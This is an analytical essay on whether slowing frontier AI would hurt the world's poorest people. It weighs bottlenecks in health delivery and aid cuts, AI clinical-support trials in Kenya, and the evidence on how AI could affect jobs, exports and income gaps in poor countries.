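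Much of the wait for HIV drugs came after scientists had invented them. The drugs took 14 years to reach half of African patients. Getting the drugs to them in seven years would have helped those patients about as much as inventing the drugs seven years earlier. People who want to slow AI can point out that a similar improvement in delivery would make up for a long pause. But someone would have to pay for that improvement, and it would help just as much without a pause.

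## Why existing cures and tools do not reach the poor

Existing tools could prevent many deaths among the worst-off. Some critics of the argument for speed conclude from this that poor people mostly lack delivery, meaning the staff, money and organisation that bring a treatment to a patient, and that faster discovery would do little for them. A clinic that has no malaria drugs today would probably lack better ones too. If these critics are right, a pause in frontier AI training would harm poor people less than one would expect from the death counts.

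### Deaths from treatable disease

By the World Health Organization's estimates, malaria, tuberculosis and measles killed about 1.9 million people in 2024.

| Disease | Deaths in 2024 | Existing tools | How far they reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria | 610,000 | Treated bed nets, preventive pills, drugs and vaccines | About half the people at risk in Sub-Saharan Africa sleep under a treated net |
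| Tuberculosis | 1.23 million | A six-month course of drugs that works for about 88% of patients without resistant strains | Health services diagnosed 8.3 million of the 10.7 million people who fell ill |
| Measles | 95,000 | A two-dose vaccine, first licensed in 1963 | 84% of children get the first dose and 76% the second |

Many of these deaths are cheap to prevent. GiveWell, which compares charities by how much good they do per dollar, estimates that its top charities save a life for roughly $3,000 to $5,500 by supplying things like bed nets and preventive malaria pills. Reaching everyone would cost more per life, because the people still without help tend to live in the places that are hardest to reach. But even at $25,000 for each of the 1.9 million deaths, the total would be about $48 billion a year. The development blog Under Development puts the largest cloud companies' projected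 AI investment at about $690 billion in a single year. Pausing AI would not move that money to clinics, though, because investors would not otherwise spend it on global health.

Poor people do need some discoveries. Malaria parasites in several African countries have begun to resist the main drug, and many mosquitoes survive the insecticide on older nets, so researchers must keep finding replacements just to maintain current protection. No vaccine protects adults well against tuberculosis. The Gates Foundation's *2025 Data Sources* (2025) estimates that the next generation of malaria tools could save 5.7 million children by 2045.

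### The fall in aid

Much of the money for delivery comes from abroad, and it is shrinking. *What the India AI summit taught us* (Latif, 2026) reports that aid from the main donor countries fell by 6 percent in real terms in 2024, and that the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that tracks aid, expected a further fall of 9 to 17 percent for 2025. The United States cancelled most programmes of its aid agency, USAID, in early 2025 and closed the agency that July.

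Child deaths then rose for the first time this century. The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, a research centre in Seattle, estimates that they fell from 10 million in 2000 to 4.6 million in 2024, then rose by about 200,000 in 2025, according to Edgecliffe-Johnson's *Gates Foundation CEO says philanthropists are ‘losing the argument’* (2026). Mark Suzman, who runs the Gates Foundation, mainly blames the withdrawal of aid. He has an interest in that explanation, and the rise comes from a model rather than a count, but a sudden loss of funds for vaccines and medicines would be expected to increase child deaths. Bill Gates has warned that 12 million more children could die by 2045 if health funding keeps falling, according to IBTimes UK's *Bill Gates Warns World Is 'Going Backwards'* (2026). That is about twice as many as his foundation expects new malaria tools to save.

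The best-known projection of the damage from the USAID cuts is by Cavalcanti and colleagues, published in The Lancet in 2025. Using data from 133 countries for 2001 to 2021, they ran a regression relating changes in each country's death rates to the USAID money it received per person, adjusting for population, income and health care. High funding was associated with death rates 15 percent lower overall and 32 percent lower among children under five. They estimated that USAID had prevented about 92 million deaths in those 21 years. A simulation based on these results projected 14 million additional deaths by 2030 if the cuts continued, including 4.5 million among young children. The uncertainty range for the total is 8.5 million to 19.7 million.

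A regression like this cannot fully separate USAID's effect from the effects of whatever arrived with it. The Global Fund and other donors expanded in many of the same countries in the same years, so the estimate may include some of their work. The 92 million also looks high, because it implies 4.4 million lives saved a year. Kenny and Sandefur of the Center for Global Development multiplied spending on each kind of programme by its estimated effect and got about 3.3 million a year for all American aid. The projection also assumes that nobody replaces the lost money, but the US government kept some HIV and malaria work going.

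Spread evenly over 2025 to 2030, the projection means about 750,000 extra child deaths a year, well above the estimated rise of 200,000 in 2025. The two figures are not fully comparable, because child deaths would probably have kept falling without the cuts, and the effects of missed vaccinations and interrupted HIV treatment build up over time. Still, the first year suggests that the true toll may be nearer the bottom of the range, 8.5 million deaths. Even those deaths would result from withdrawing tools that already exist.

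### Where delivery breaks down

A child with severe malaria needs a health worker who recognises the illness, a drug in stock, and sometimes a hospital within reach. She can die if any one of these is missing, so a programme that supplies only one may save few lives.

Staff are scarce, and those on the payroll do not always come to work. When researchers made unannounced visits to clinics in six developing countries in the early 2000s, they found 35 percent of the health workers absent. Under Development notes that about 600 million people in Sub-Saharan Africa, roughly half the population, have no electricity, and without it a clinic struggles to keep vaccines cold or run an oxygen machine.

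The same blog gives examples of AI tools whose benefits would be limited by shortages later in treatment. Software can now help a midwife read an ultrasound scan and spot a dangerous pregnancy, but the mother still needs to reach a surgeon and a blood supply in time. About 90 percent of breast cancer patients in the United States survive five years, compared with about 40 percent in South Africa. According to the blog, earlier detection by AI probably would not close much of that gap where cancer drugs and radiotherapy are scarce. This probably underestimates the value of detection, since many South African patients first see a doctor after the cancer has spread. Digital patient records are also scarce. In a 2024 survey of doctors in Bangladesh, 5 percent kept them and more than half used paper.

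Money can also disappear before it reaches the people it is meant for. The economists Reinikka and Svensson traced grants that Uganda's government sent to primary schools in the early 1990s and found that the schools received only 13 percent of the money. Local officials and politicians kept most of the rest.

Some leaders lose little when services fail. *What Do Increasing AI Capabilities Mean For Global Health and Development?* (2026), from the think tank Rethink Priorities, applies a theory made famous by the economists Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson. In this theory, institutions are "inclusive" when they protect most people's property and limit the power of the elite, and "extractive" when they let a few people take what others produce. A government that lives off a cobalt mine has much less reason to keep its citizens healthy and educated than one that lives off their work. New technology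 may simply strengthen the rulers who depend on the mine.

On this view, AI could make matters worse. Rethink Priorities points out that AI makes surveillance cheaper, so a ruler can suppress complaints about a bad clinic for less than it would cost to improve it. Automation could also reduce elites' need for healthy workers, and demand for the minerals in computer hardware could enrich extractive governments. So far, the evidence for these arguments about incentives is mostly historical parallels and a few recent cases.

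The theory explains growth better than it explains health. Child deaths have halved since 2000, although most poor countries did not acquire inclusive institutions in that time. Rwanda and Ethiopia cut child deaths steeply under governments that tolerated little opposition. Donors often ran vaccination and malaria programmes with only modest help from the state, so the loss of their money matters a great deal. Even where weak institutions make it hard for AI to enrich a country, a well-funded programme can still save lives.

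### The Penda Health trials

Poor care kills many people who do reach a clinic. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues point out in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* that about 60 percent of deaths from treatable conditions in low- and middle-income countries occur among patients who had already seen a health worker. An AI system that corrects a clinician's mistakes might save some of these patients.

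The best test comes from Penda Health, a chain of clinics in and around Nairobi. Its patients mostly see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a supervised internship. A tool called AI Consult reads the officer's notes during the visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. The officer must look at a red signal before continuing.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to officers with and without the tool. Doctors who reviewed the notes found 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors in the AI group. In follow-up calls, 3.8 percent of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3 percent of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Many of the researchers worked for Penda or for OpenAI, whose model the tool used.

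Agweyu and colleagues then ran a randomised trial funded by the Gates Foundation, according to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. Between April and July 2025 they assigned 52 clinical officers to use AI Consult and 51 to work without it, and followed 9,691 patients. An expert panel judged that treatment had failed within 14 days for 2.2 percent of patients in the AI group and 2.0 percent in the other.

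The two groups of officers saw very different numbers of patients at some clinics, so the researchers adjusted for clinic and officer. After that adjustment, the odds of failure were instead 23 percent lower with AI, but the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 45 percent lower to 8 percent higher. Their central estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients. The model costs four cents a patient to use, so that would be about $8 per failure avoided. This is a very good price if the effect is real, but it excludes the computers, records and staff the tool depends on.

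The officers with AI wrote better notes and more appropriate treatment plans, but they often did not fully follow its advice. Reviewers rated about 92 percent of a sample of 1,000 red alerts safe and appropriate, or mostly so. Officers followed 20 percent of them fully, 57 percent partly and 23 percent not at all, and the reviewers thought the officer's choice was justified in only 28 percent of cases.

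A correct diagnosis often did not lead to treatment. Of 285 adults whom the officers newly diagnosed with high blood pressure, only 59 started treatment. Some of the others may have needed a second reading or a change of diet first, but the tool did not noticeably raise the number who got treatment.

The trial could easily have missed benefits that take longer than two weeks to appear. Vyonne Njeri, a Penda clinical officer, told Michigan Public (2026) that AI Consult had helped her find a baby's heart defect she would otherwise have missed. She also said that patients still need trained staff and clinics they can get to and trust (Ezeobi, 2026, *How Gates Foundation is Championing AI to Address Africa's Development Challenges*).

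Penda is also an unusually good place to introduce such a tool. It has had electronic records since 2017. In 2019 and 2020, before it used any language model, it added simple automated reminders to those records and worked on quality in other ways. Within a year, the share of its care that followed national guidelines rose from 40 to over 90 percent. Many rural clinics could not yet add even simple reminders like these.

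### Advice for businesses, and models that failed locally

*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, by Otis and colleagues, reports an experiment with 640 small business owners in Kenya. Half received a standard business guide, and the others could ask an adviser built on GPT-4 for help over WhatsApp. After five months, the adviser had made no difference on average to revenue and profit. Compared with similar owners who got the guide, those whose businesses had been doing well at the start did about 15 percent better with the adviser, and those whose businesses had been doing badly did about 8 percent worse.

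The researchers looked for an explanation in the messages. Both groups were about equally willing to ask for advice, but the weaker owners asked about harder problems, where general advice may have been less useful or riskier to follow. This explanation is tentative because the analysis was exploratory. Even the weaker owners had a smartphone and a business, which many extremely poor people lack. For the argument about the worst-off, the weaker owners' loss matters more than the zero average, because it suggests that equal access to a tool can widen a gap.

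Some diagnostic models have done badly on patients unlike those in their training data. *Under Development* describes a tuberculosis model that flagged only about a quarter of the abnormal X-rays in a South African screening study. The developers of a skin disease app reported about 70 percent accuracy on mostly light-skinned patients. When researchers tested it on dark skin in Uganda, the correct diagnosis was among its top five suggestions only 17 percent of the time, and never for fungal infections, the most common condition in the sample. The app is several years old, but newer general models scored under 20 percent on West African images of neglected diseases such as leprosy and yaws.

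The X-ray problem is easier to solve than the skin problem because clinics can adjust the tuberculosis software. It gives each image a score, and the clinic chooses how high the score must be before it sends someone for a sputum test. In 2021 Fehr and colleagues reported on 9,914 people they had screened in rural South Africa after lowering that threshold in a pilot. The software caught as many tuberculosis cases as a radiologist, though with more false alarms, and a newer version matched the radiologist on both. The skin app, by contrast, needs many more pictures of African patients, which someone has to collect and label.

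### Could AI fix delivery itself?

Defenders of AI can answer that AI could also improve delivery. Gates makes this case in the Gates Foundation's *Goalkeepers 2026 Report* (2026), an annual review of progress in health and poverty. He describes Gaudence Ngendahayo, a community health worker in Rwanda who goes from home to home deciding which sick children need a clinic. He suggests that a phone with AI could help her recognise danger signs, refer patients in time and predict which medicines will run out.

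The Gates Foundation's report includes projections that about 900 million people will still be extremely poor in 2045, and that over 3 million children a year will still die of preventable diseases, according to Spider's Web's *Bill Gates kładzie na stół miliard dolarów* (2026). The foundation has promised at least $1 billion for AI over two years. Hindustan Times' *Gates Foundation commits $1 billion to help build and deliver equitable AI* reports that 40 percent will go to health, 40 percent to education, and the rest to farming and digital foundations such as data in neglected languages.

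**Staff.** AI has the most to offer in easing the shortage of health workers. Sub-Saharan Africa is short about 5.6 million of them, according to an OpenAI estimate reported in Observer's *Bill Gates Is Spending $1 Billion* (2026). Kenya has 240 radiologists for more than 56 million people and may need over 5,000, according to the Tony Blair Institute's *The Risk of Standing Still*. Software that reads chest X-rays can do a large part of a missing specialist's job, and the World Health Organization has recommended it for tuberculosis screening since 2021. The Penda results give less reason to expect that much from a general assistant, which still needs a clinical officer to examine the patient and act on the advice.

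**Records and administration.** At a meeting covered in Devex's *Low-resource nations may leapfrog wealthier ones in using AI for health*, Gates said AI could take over paperwork and appointments, and Rwanda's technology minister hoped it would relieve the country's 60,000 community health workers of administrative tasks. This is plausible because language models are good at summarising and filling in forms, but a clinic with paper files must first digitise them. At Penda, the median visit lasted 11 minutes with or without AI Consult, a tool that checks notes and was not meant to save time.

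A forecast can prevent a shortage only if a warehouse has the drug and someone can deliver it. Rwanda solved part of the transport problem with Zipline's delivery drones, and researchers found that hospitals using them threw away 67 percent less expired blood. *Reimagining Healthcare Through Entrepreneurship and Technology* (allAfrica, 2026) credits the drones to engineers, and they did not need a frontier model. AI also does little to bring electricity to villages, and data centres compete for some of the equipment needed to do it.

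AI could make each aid dollar go further. Latif notes that only 12 percent of USAID's funding went directly to local organisations, partly because large contractors could handle the compliance work, which software might now make cheaper. Yet Suzman told Bishop (2026), in *Gates Foundation bets $1B on AI to boost global health*, that such efficiencies cannot make up for the billions that governments have cut. If the $400 million meant for health went instead to bed nets and similar programmes, it could prevent about 80,000 deaths at $5,000 a life, as long as those programmes could expand that far without becoming much more expensive. AI tools for clinics should have to prevent more deaths than that for the same money, though some of the $400 million will go to new drugs and vaccines, whose benefits would come later.

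**Corruption and political will.** Software can detect missing funds or absent staff, but someone in power has to act on what it finds. Banerjee, Duflo and Glennerster studied a scheme in Rajasthan, India, in which nurses stamped the time at their clinics and lost pay for unexplained absence. Attendance rose sharply at first. Then local health officials began to excuse more and more absences, and within a year and a half the scheme had no effect. In Uganda, the government wanted its school grants to reach schools, and it used a cheap tool, newspapers, to publish how much it had sent to each district. By 2001 schools were receiving more than 80 percent of their money, although other reforms may have helped.

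Most of what AI can do for delivery does not depend on stronger models, so it could go ahead during a pause in frontier training. Korom and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the main bottleneck in health AI was "no longer better models" but putting them to use, although seven of the study's 18 authors worked at OpenAI, which has a commercial interest in better models. Bilal Mateen, who co-wrote the randomised trial, argues in *When developing AI for health, scale needs rails* that African health AI depends as much on "boring infrastructure" as on investment. Gates wants faster deployment in poor countries. In allAfrica's *Bill Gates Urges Early AI Rollout in Africa to Narrow Health Gap* (2026), he warns against waiting until rich countries have benefited, and his foundation's *Five things to know about how AI can benefit everyone* (2026) identifies the next 12 to 18 months as the time to act.

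Stronger models could still help later. The Penda trial used GPT-4o, which newer systems have long surpassed. An AI agent that could run a district's ordering, payroll and patient reminders with little supervision would do much more than a tool that checks notes, but nobody has tested one in a poor country's health service. It would also need reliable data and permission from officials, and in Rajasthan officials let a working scheme fail.

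## AI, jobs and growth in poor countries

Better clinics keep poor people alive, but to leave poverty people need to earn more. In much of East Asia, earnings rose after poor countries used their low wages to win work that rich countries would pay for. AI could take that advantage away. If it did, faster AI would create poverty as well as relieve it, and premise 1 would be in doubt. But AI could also make farms, offices and small firms in poor countries more productive, and then a delay would keep people poor for longer.

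### Growth through low-wage exports

In the early 1960s South Korea was about as poor as Ghana. Its firms began by exporting plywood, wigs and cheap clothes, then moved on to steel, ships and cars. Korean workers could make the same goods as workers in rich countries for a fraction of the labour cost. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Could Undermine Emerging Economies*, this cost advantage was central to the country's success, though Korea also had strong economic institutions and American support. Taiwan took a similar path at about the same time, and China and Vietnam did so later. Bangladesh still relies on its garment factories, which employ about four million people, most of them women.

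Factories suit poor countries partly because someone who left school at twelve can learn the work within weeks. The world market is also so large that a small country can sell more shirts without pushing down the price. In 2013 the economist Dani Rodrik found that output per worker in factory industries tends to catch up with the world's leaders by 2 to 3 percent a year, even in countries with weak institutions, but whole economies show no such tendency. Rethink Priorities regards labour-intensive manufacturing for export as the most reliable route by which poor countries have caught up with rich ones.

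Low-wage exports were only part of the reason poverty fell, however. Ravallion and Chen found that growth in farming reduced Chinese poverty far more between 1980 and 2001 than growth in industry or services did. Factory jobs are also not always welcome. In a randomised trial at five Ethiopian firms, Blattman and Dercon found that most applicants who got a factory job soon quit, that the jobs barely raised incomes, and that serious health problems became more common.

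### Premature deindustrialisation

Premature deindustrialisation is the loss of factory jobs in a country before it has grown rich through them. Rodrik documented it in 2016 with data on 42 countries going back to the middle of the twentieth century. As a country gets richer, the share of its workers in factories normally rises and then falls, so a graph of that share against income looks like a hump. He fitted the hump with an equation of roughly this form:

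factory share = a + b₁ ln(population) + b₂ (ln population)² + c₁ ln(income) + c₂ (ln income)² + country effect + decade effect

A positive c₁ and a negative c₂ produce the hump. The decade effects compare the factory share in a given decade with the share at the same income and population in an earlier one. Rodrik found that these effects became more negative over time. Countries that have peaked since 1990 did so at about 40 percent of the income at which earlier countries peaked. Factory employment in Britain, Sweden and Italy peaked when income per person was around $14,000 in 1990 prices. In India and many African countries it seems to have peaked at about $700.

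Machines account for much of the loss of factory jobs in rich countries. For poor countries, Rodrik puts more weight on trade, because those that opened their markets had to compete with cheaper foreign goods. Asian exporters largely avoided these losses, while Latin America did badly.

Using later data, Kruse, Mensah, Sen and de Vries found that manufacturing's share of employment in Sub-Saharan Africa had risen again since the 2000s, though mostly in small unregistered firms, which rarely export. In Tanzania and Ethiopia, Diao, Ellis, McMillan and Rodrik found that larger factories had become more productive but hired few people, since they used machines designed for countries where labour is expensive. Acemoglu (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence in Developing Countries*, expected AI to worsen this mismatch.

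Most of the decline Rodrik measured happened before AI could have had much effect on it. A pause in AI development would not bring those factory jobs back, although it might protect some of the ones that remain.

### When cheap labour stops being an advantage

A clothing company in Ohio orders shirts from Dhaka when the saving on wages is larger than the extra cost of distance. If workers are equally productive in both places, the poor country's advantage per shirt is:

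L × (w_rich − w_poor) − s

Here L is the hours of labour in a shirt, the two w's are hourly wages, and s is the extra cost of shipping, delay and risk. In a made-up example, wages are $20 an hour at home and $1 in Dhaka, and s is $2. A shirt that takes half an hour to sew is $7.50 cheaper from Dhaka. If machines cut the labour to six minutes, the saving on wages falls to $1.90, which is less than s, so the company does better at home even though wages in Dhaka haven't changed.

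In INET's *Artificial Intelligence Could Mean Large Increases in Prosperity*, Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz summarise their theory that labour-saving AI may undo the gains globalisation brought to developing countries. These countries mostly sell labour and natural resources. A technology that needs less of either lowers the price of what they sell compared with what they buy, so a whole country can end up poorer even as the world gets richer.

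The Argument's *We may miss the sweatshops* points out that rich countries already have the basic tools to support people who lose out from AI, taxation and a safety net, but asks whether the global poor will be left out. Bangladesh, for example, cannot tax an AI company in California. Kenneth Rogoff makes a similar point in El Economista's *La clase baja permanente de la economía de la IA* (2026). South Korea and Taiwan have a place in the AI supply chain and profits they could redistribute, but most countries in Africa and Latin America would have no such windfall to cushion job losses.

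The theory depends on machines that do manual work cheaply, and clothing production has been slow to automate because cloth bends and slips. Adidas opened highly automated shoe factories in Germany and the United States, closed both by 2020, and moved some of the technology to suppliers in Asia. Better AI may solve the problem of handling cloth, since a robot's ability to see and adjust its grip depends heavily on software. In 2011 Justin Lin, then the World Bank's chief economist, expected rising Chinese wages to push tens of millions of factory jobs to poorer countries. China now installs more than half of the world's new industrial robots, which could keep much of that work there.

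### Call centres and software

As factory jobs became harder to attract, exporting office work looked like a substitute. Philippine call centres and back offices employed about 1.8 million people in 2024, and India's technology and outsourcing industry employed more than five million. Tadepalli (2026), in *Six takes on AI and global development*, calls this kind of growth dead "for obvious reasons". He was a development economist before he moved into AI safety, and he warns readers that his opinions on the subject are worth very little.

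The evidence on how AI affects jobs in poor countries is mixed. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied about 5,000 customer-support agents, most of them in the Philippines, after their employer introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies. The agents resolved about 15 percent more problems per hour, and the least skilled gained about 30 percent. At that rate the same calls need about 13 percent fewer hours, so jobs are lost unless clients send more work. Clients did send more work for some years, and Philippine employment kept growing through 2024. But that assistant relied on a language model from 2020. An AI agent that handles the whole call replaces the worker instead of making her faster.

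Job advertisements show early signs of this. World Bank economists reported in 2025 that, after ChatGPT appeared, South Asian advertisements for the office jobs AI could most easily replace fell by about a fifth relative to those for other jobs.

Few of these workers are among the worst-off. The Philippine industry employs less than 4 percent of the country's workers, and many of its employees have been to college. The loss of these jobs would affect the poorer relatives these workers support, and poorer people in countries such as Kenya and Rwanda, which hoped to follow India and the Philippines. Tadepalli thinks other countries could not easily have done so anyway, in which case they would lose less than it seems.

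Rodrik now favours services sold within the country, such as shops and transport, which AI threatens less because the work is physical. Tadepalli objects that transport and shops need goods to carry and sell, so they cannot grow far without manufacturing. The objection is weaker if a country can import the goods, but then it has to export something to pay for them.

### Which jobs are at risk

The World Bank estimates in its *World Development Report 2026* that generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, puts 4.5 percent of existing jobs in low- and middle-income countries at risk of automation, compared with 14.2 percent in high-income countries. AI could make 16.2 percent of jobs in the poorer countries considerably more productive, close to the 18.7 percent in the richer ones. In the poorer countries, between three and four jobs could become more productive for each one at risk,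 compared with 1.3 in the richer countries.

A smaller share of jobs is at risk from AI in poor countries than in rich ones, mainly because most people in poor countries do manual work. In many low-income countries the share is close to zero, according to *Can AI do in a decade what might otherwise take a century?* But developing countries have 80 percent of the world's workers, according to the World Bank's *AI’s impact on jobs may be smaller in developing countries*. If there are about 3.5 billion workers worldwide, the 4.5 percent of jobs at risk in developing countries comes to about 126 million, compared with about 99 million in rich countries.

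Garg, Crosta and Baier (2026), in *Global Automation Atlas*, used a language model to judge whether existing technology of any kind could take over a substantial part of the labour in 18,797 work tasks in 124 economies, given local conditions. The share of tasks open to automation ranged from 3.3 percent in South Sudan to 61.6 percent in China. Judging every country by American conditions would exaggerate the danger to the poorest, because 43 percent of tasks in low-income countries could be automated in the United States but not locally, often for lack of machinery, digital records or connected systems.

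When a task in a poor country can be automated, though, automation is more likely to replace the worker than to help her. Ordinary rule-based software accounts for more than half of such tasks in low-income countries, and AI is central to only about 35 percent, compared with over 70 percent in the richest countries. Where AI is central, it still mostly replaces labour in low- and middle-income countries, which conflicts with the World Bank's hope that it will amplify what workers can do. The ratings are a model's judgements, but they improved predictions of how advanced firms' technology was in 11 of the 12 countries that Garg and colleagues had left out when fitting their statistical model.

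Neither estimate includes jobs that nobody has created yet. If AI keeps a garment factory from opening in Malawi, no existing job is at risk, so the 4.5 percent figure does not change. But losing the chance of a factory job matters more to a farmer's daughter there than the risk AI poses to existing jobs. Africa needs 21 million new jobs a year to keep pace with its population, according to The Korea Times' *From AI boom to economic bust* (2026). Sub-Saharan Africa is also 3.4 percent poorer than it was a decade ago.

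The World Bank is optimistic, but it assumes that governments will close the gaps in electricity, skills and institutions. It advises governments to adopt existing tools, adapt them to local needs, and only later try to build their own frontier systems.

### "Will AI Growth Reach the Developing World?"

*Will AI Growth Reach the Developing World?* (Björkegren, Lagakos and VanVuren, 2026) simulates what AI would do to incomes in rich and poor countries. According to Infobae's *Inteligencia Artificial* (2026), the study distinguishes three groups of workers. AI makes some more valuable, such as managers and experts who can direct it and judge its work. It can replace others, such as translators and routine programmers. Low-skilled manual workers notice little change.

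Poor countries have few of the workers whom AI makes more productive. Björkegren writes in *The intelligence is plenty but the workers are few* (2026) that fewer than 10 percent of workers in low- and middle-income countries do skilled knowledge work, compared with 41 percent in high-income countries. A simplified example, which is not the economists' model, shows how much this can matter. Suppose every worker produces the same amount, and AI doubles the output of each knowledge worker and does nothing for anyone else. The rich country's output rises by 41 percent and the poor country's by 10 percent, so the ratio between them grows by 28 percent (1.41 / 1.10 = 1.28). *AI and the Global Productivity Divide* (2025), an OECD paper, gives a similar reason for expecting poorer countries to gain less, which is that they have few knowledge-intensive services.

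Firms in poor countries may also be unable to afford AI that is technically available to them if computing capacity is limited and American firms, which earn more from each unit of it, pay more. The size of this effect depends on how long capacity stays scarce. Infobae notes that the price of AI at the level of GPT-3, a language model from 2020, fell a thousandfold in three years, while electricity took a century to become that much cheaper. Because older capabilities become cheap quickly, high prices would mainly keep poor countries from the newest ones.

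Athey and Scott Morton (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*, consider a country that imports AI from suppliers with the power to raise prices. The real wages of workers displaced by AI may fall when AI is cheap, and fall again if suppliers later raise prices. A country that reorganises its offices around foreign AI would have reason to want several suppliers.

In about half of the scenarios Björkegren and colleagues simulate, the income gap between rich and poor countries widens by at least 40 percent. The economists chose which scenarios to include, so this share is not the probability of such an outcome. In the optimistic scenarios, poor countries acquire the skills they lack and spread the technology quickly, and AI may even help them catch up.

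Björkegren and colleagues also test policies, according to e15's *Nerovnost není chudoba. Proč AI rozvojovému světu pomůže, i když bohatí utečou*. They find that subsidising computing power for poor countries is extremely inefficient, as one would expect if those countries lack people who can use it. The gap would widen even if rich countries gave away 5 percent of their GDP each year. Only a faster spread of foreign knowledge, technology and management methods makes much difference.

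If the money reached the people it was for, transferring 5 percent of rich countries' output to poor countries each year could end extreme poverty, even though it would not close the gap between countries. Rich countries produce roughly $65 trillion a year, so 5 percent is more than $3 trillion, about fifteen times what they now give in aid. Shared among the 811 million people in extreme poverty, it would come to about $4,000 each, more than three times the poverty line of about $1,100 a year.

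### A wider gap and richer poor

Tyler Cowen, an economist who writes the blog Marginal Revolution, objected soon after the paper appeared that its gloomy result comes from peculiar assumptions (e15). In the model, AI makes legal services in Africa much cheaper but does nothing for farming. Yet AI already improves rainfall forecasts, manages irrigation and helps breeders develop hardier crops, which matter far more to poor regions than cheaper legal services. The objection is serious because most of the extremely poor live in the countryside and farming did much to reduce poverty in China.

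Björkegren might answer with a point from his essay, where he doubts that even millions of data scientists working for small farms would achieve much, because other things hold farming back. Maize yields in the United States often exceed 10 tonnes per hectare, compared with 2 to 3 tonnes in many parts of Sub-Saharan Africa. Down To Earth's *AI offers promise for agriculture, but smallholder farmers risk being left behind* attributes the difference to things like fertiliser, irrigation, seeds and roads. Advice cannot replace fertiliser, though a good forecast can help a farmer judge when buying it is worth the risk. Assuming no gain at all in farming is probably too pessimistic, but a modest gain would not overturn the result.

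Cowen also doubts that Africans would soon have all the legal help they want, since most cannot afford a lawyer. Björkegren's essay reports that 90 percent of Kenyans resolve disputes outside the formal justice system, which supports Cowen's point. Still, people who would benefit from legal advice may not be able to pay much for it, in which case cheaper advice would improve their security more than their measured income.

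The e15 columnist makes the more basic objection that inequality is not poverty. AI could widen the gap between New York and Nairobi while making almost everyone in Nairobi better off. Suppose the 40 percent is an increase in the ratio of rich-country to poor-country income. The poor country's growth factor is then the rich country's divided by 1.4. If AI doubles incomes in the rich country, incomes in the poor country rise by about 43 percent. If AI raises rich incomes by 40 percent, poor incomes stay the same, and if it raises rich incomes by 20 percent, poor incomes fall by about 14 percent. Whether poor people gain therefore depends as much on how much rich countries gain as on how much the gap widens.

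Incomes in poor countries have grown before while the gap with rich countries widened, but the gains were small. According to a World Bank study cited by Infobae, income per person rose by about 775 percent in the United States between 1870 and 1990, but by only 60 percent, or about 0.4 percent a year, in economies such as Chad and Ethiopia. Chadians became richer, but most were still extremely poor after 120 years.

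A country can become richer than it is today and still be poorer than it would have been without AI, if AI closes off factory jobs that would have raised its income further. The loss of those jobs counts when deciding whether to speed up AI. The objection shows that a wider gap need not be bad for the poor, but it does not establish that they would do better with faster AI.

### Models in which the poor gain

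*What will AI do to global inequality*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses a simple trade model with skilled and unskilled workers, in which poor countries have a good chance of benefiting from AI. Suppose a country grows 100 units of food, eats 60 and exports 40 at $1 each. It spends the $40 on 10 units of foreign expert services, such as engineering or medical advice, at $4 each. If AI cuts the price of these services to $2, the country can buy the same 10 units and have $20 left, even if it doesn't use AI itself.

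The model's result reverses if AI makes manual work abundant. In Korinek and Stiglitz's case, robots abroad can grow food and sew shirts cheaply, so the price of what the country sells falls and it can afford fewer expert services than before. The order in which AI learns different kinds of work therefore matters a great deal. If AI replaces lawyers and programmers twenty years before robots replace farm workers, a food exporter gets twenty years of cheaper imports. The Philippines, which sells office work, would lose during those years.

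The forum post measures skill by years of formal education, which is a poor guide to which jobs AI can do. Readers questioned this definition, and one asked whether a translator with a master's degree in literature counts as more skilled than a McKinsey consultant with a bachelor's in economics. The model also treats a country as one buyer, but poor families spend most of their budget on food. They gain little from cheap engineering unless it improves their clinic or school or lowers food prices.

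In *How to accelerate catch-up growth after transformative AI* (2026), Rafael Proenca assumes that AI transforms rich economies and asks how poor ones could follow. He expects growth through labour-intensive exports to stop working, because the know-how that workers once had to learn would be built into machines. A country could then catch up by acquiring machines. Tadepalli, who admires the proposal, gives self-driving tractors, crop-spraying drones and warehouse robots as examples. In principle this could be faster than the Korean route, since a country can import a tractor more quickly than it can train a generation of engineers.

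His earlier model, published by the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, links growth to the share of work that machines do. Each equal step in that share multiplies the growth rate by the same factor. If growth were 2 percent a year with no automation and 20 percent with full automation, it would be about 3.6 percent when machines did a quarter of the work and 6.3 percent when they did half. So countries that automate late fall behind quickly. He estimates that late adoption leaves incomes in the developing world at about a fifth of what they would be without the lag, and that each year of earlier adoption is worth about $42.6 trillion. These estimates depend on AI producing very rapid growth in rich countries, which he assumes but does not predict.

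The main difficulty is buying the machines. A poor country must pay for imports with exports, which Proenca expects to become harder, and he notes that capital tends to flow from poor countries to rich ones. Many governments could not cover the shortfall. The Center for Global Development's *Developing Countries Can’t Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race* (2026) warns that they already carry heavy debts. Countries that sell copper or other minerals can pay more easily. A spraying drone raises the income of the farmer who owns it, but the labourer who used to spray the field needs another job or a share of the proceeds. Low-income countries collect little tax, so the labourer may never receive that share. Growth through machines is therefore less likely to help the worst-off than growth through jobs.

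### Would a slower pace give these countries time?

A pause would postpone the gains from AI in poor countries unless the lag before they adopt it shrank by at least the length of the pause. As with HIV drugs, someone would have to pay to shorten that lag, in this case by building power lines and training teachers. That work would help just as much without a pause.

The argument for slowing down is stronger for job losses, which can reach a poor country much faster than gains. If a bank in Ohio replaces its call centre in Manila with an AI agent, the workers there lose their jobs within months, even if no Philippine firm uses AI. The gains from using AI at home come only once a country has the electricity, skills and digital records. A pause would give call-centre workers a few more years of wages, and their government more time to find them other work. But it would protect them only from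 abilities that AI does not yet have, because clients could keep using existing models. To save call-centre jobs from today's systems, rich countries would have to restrict how companies use those systems, which would also raise prices for everyone who buys the service.

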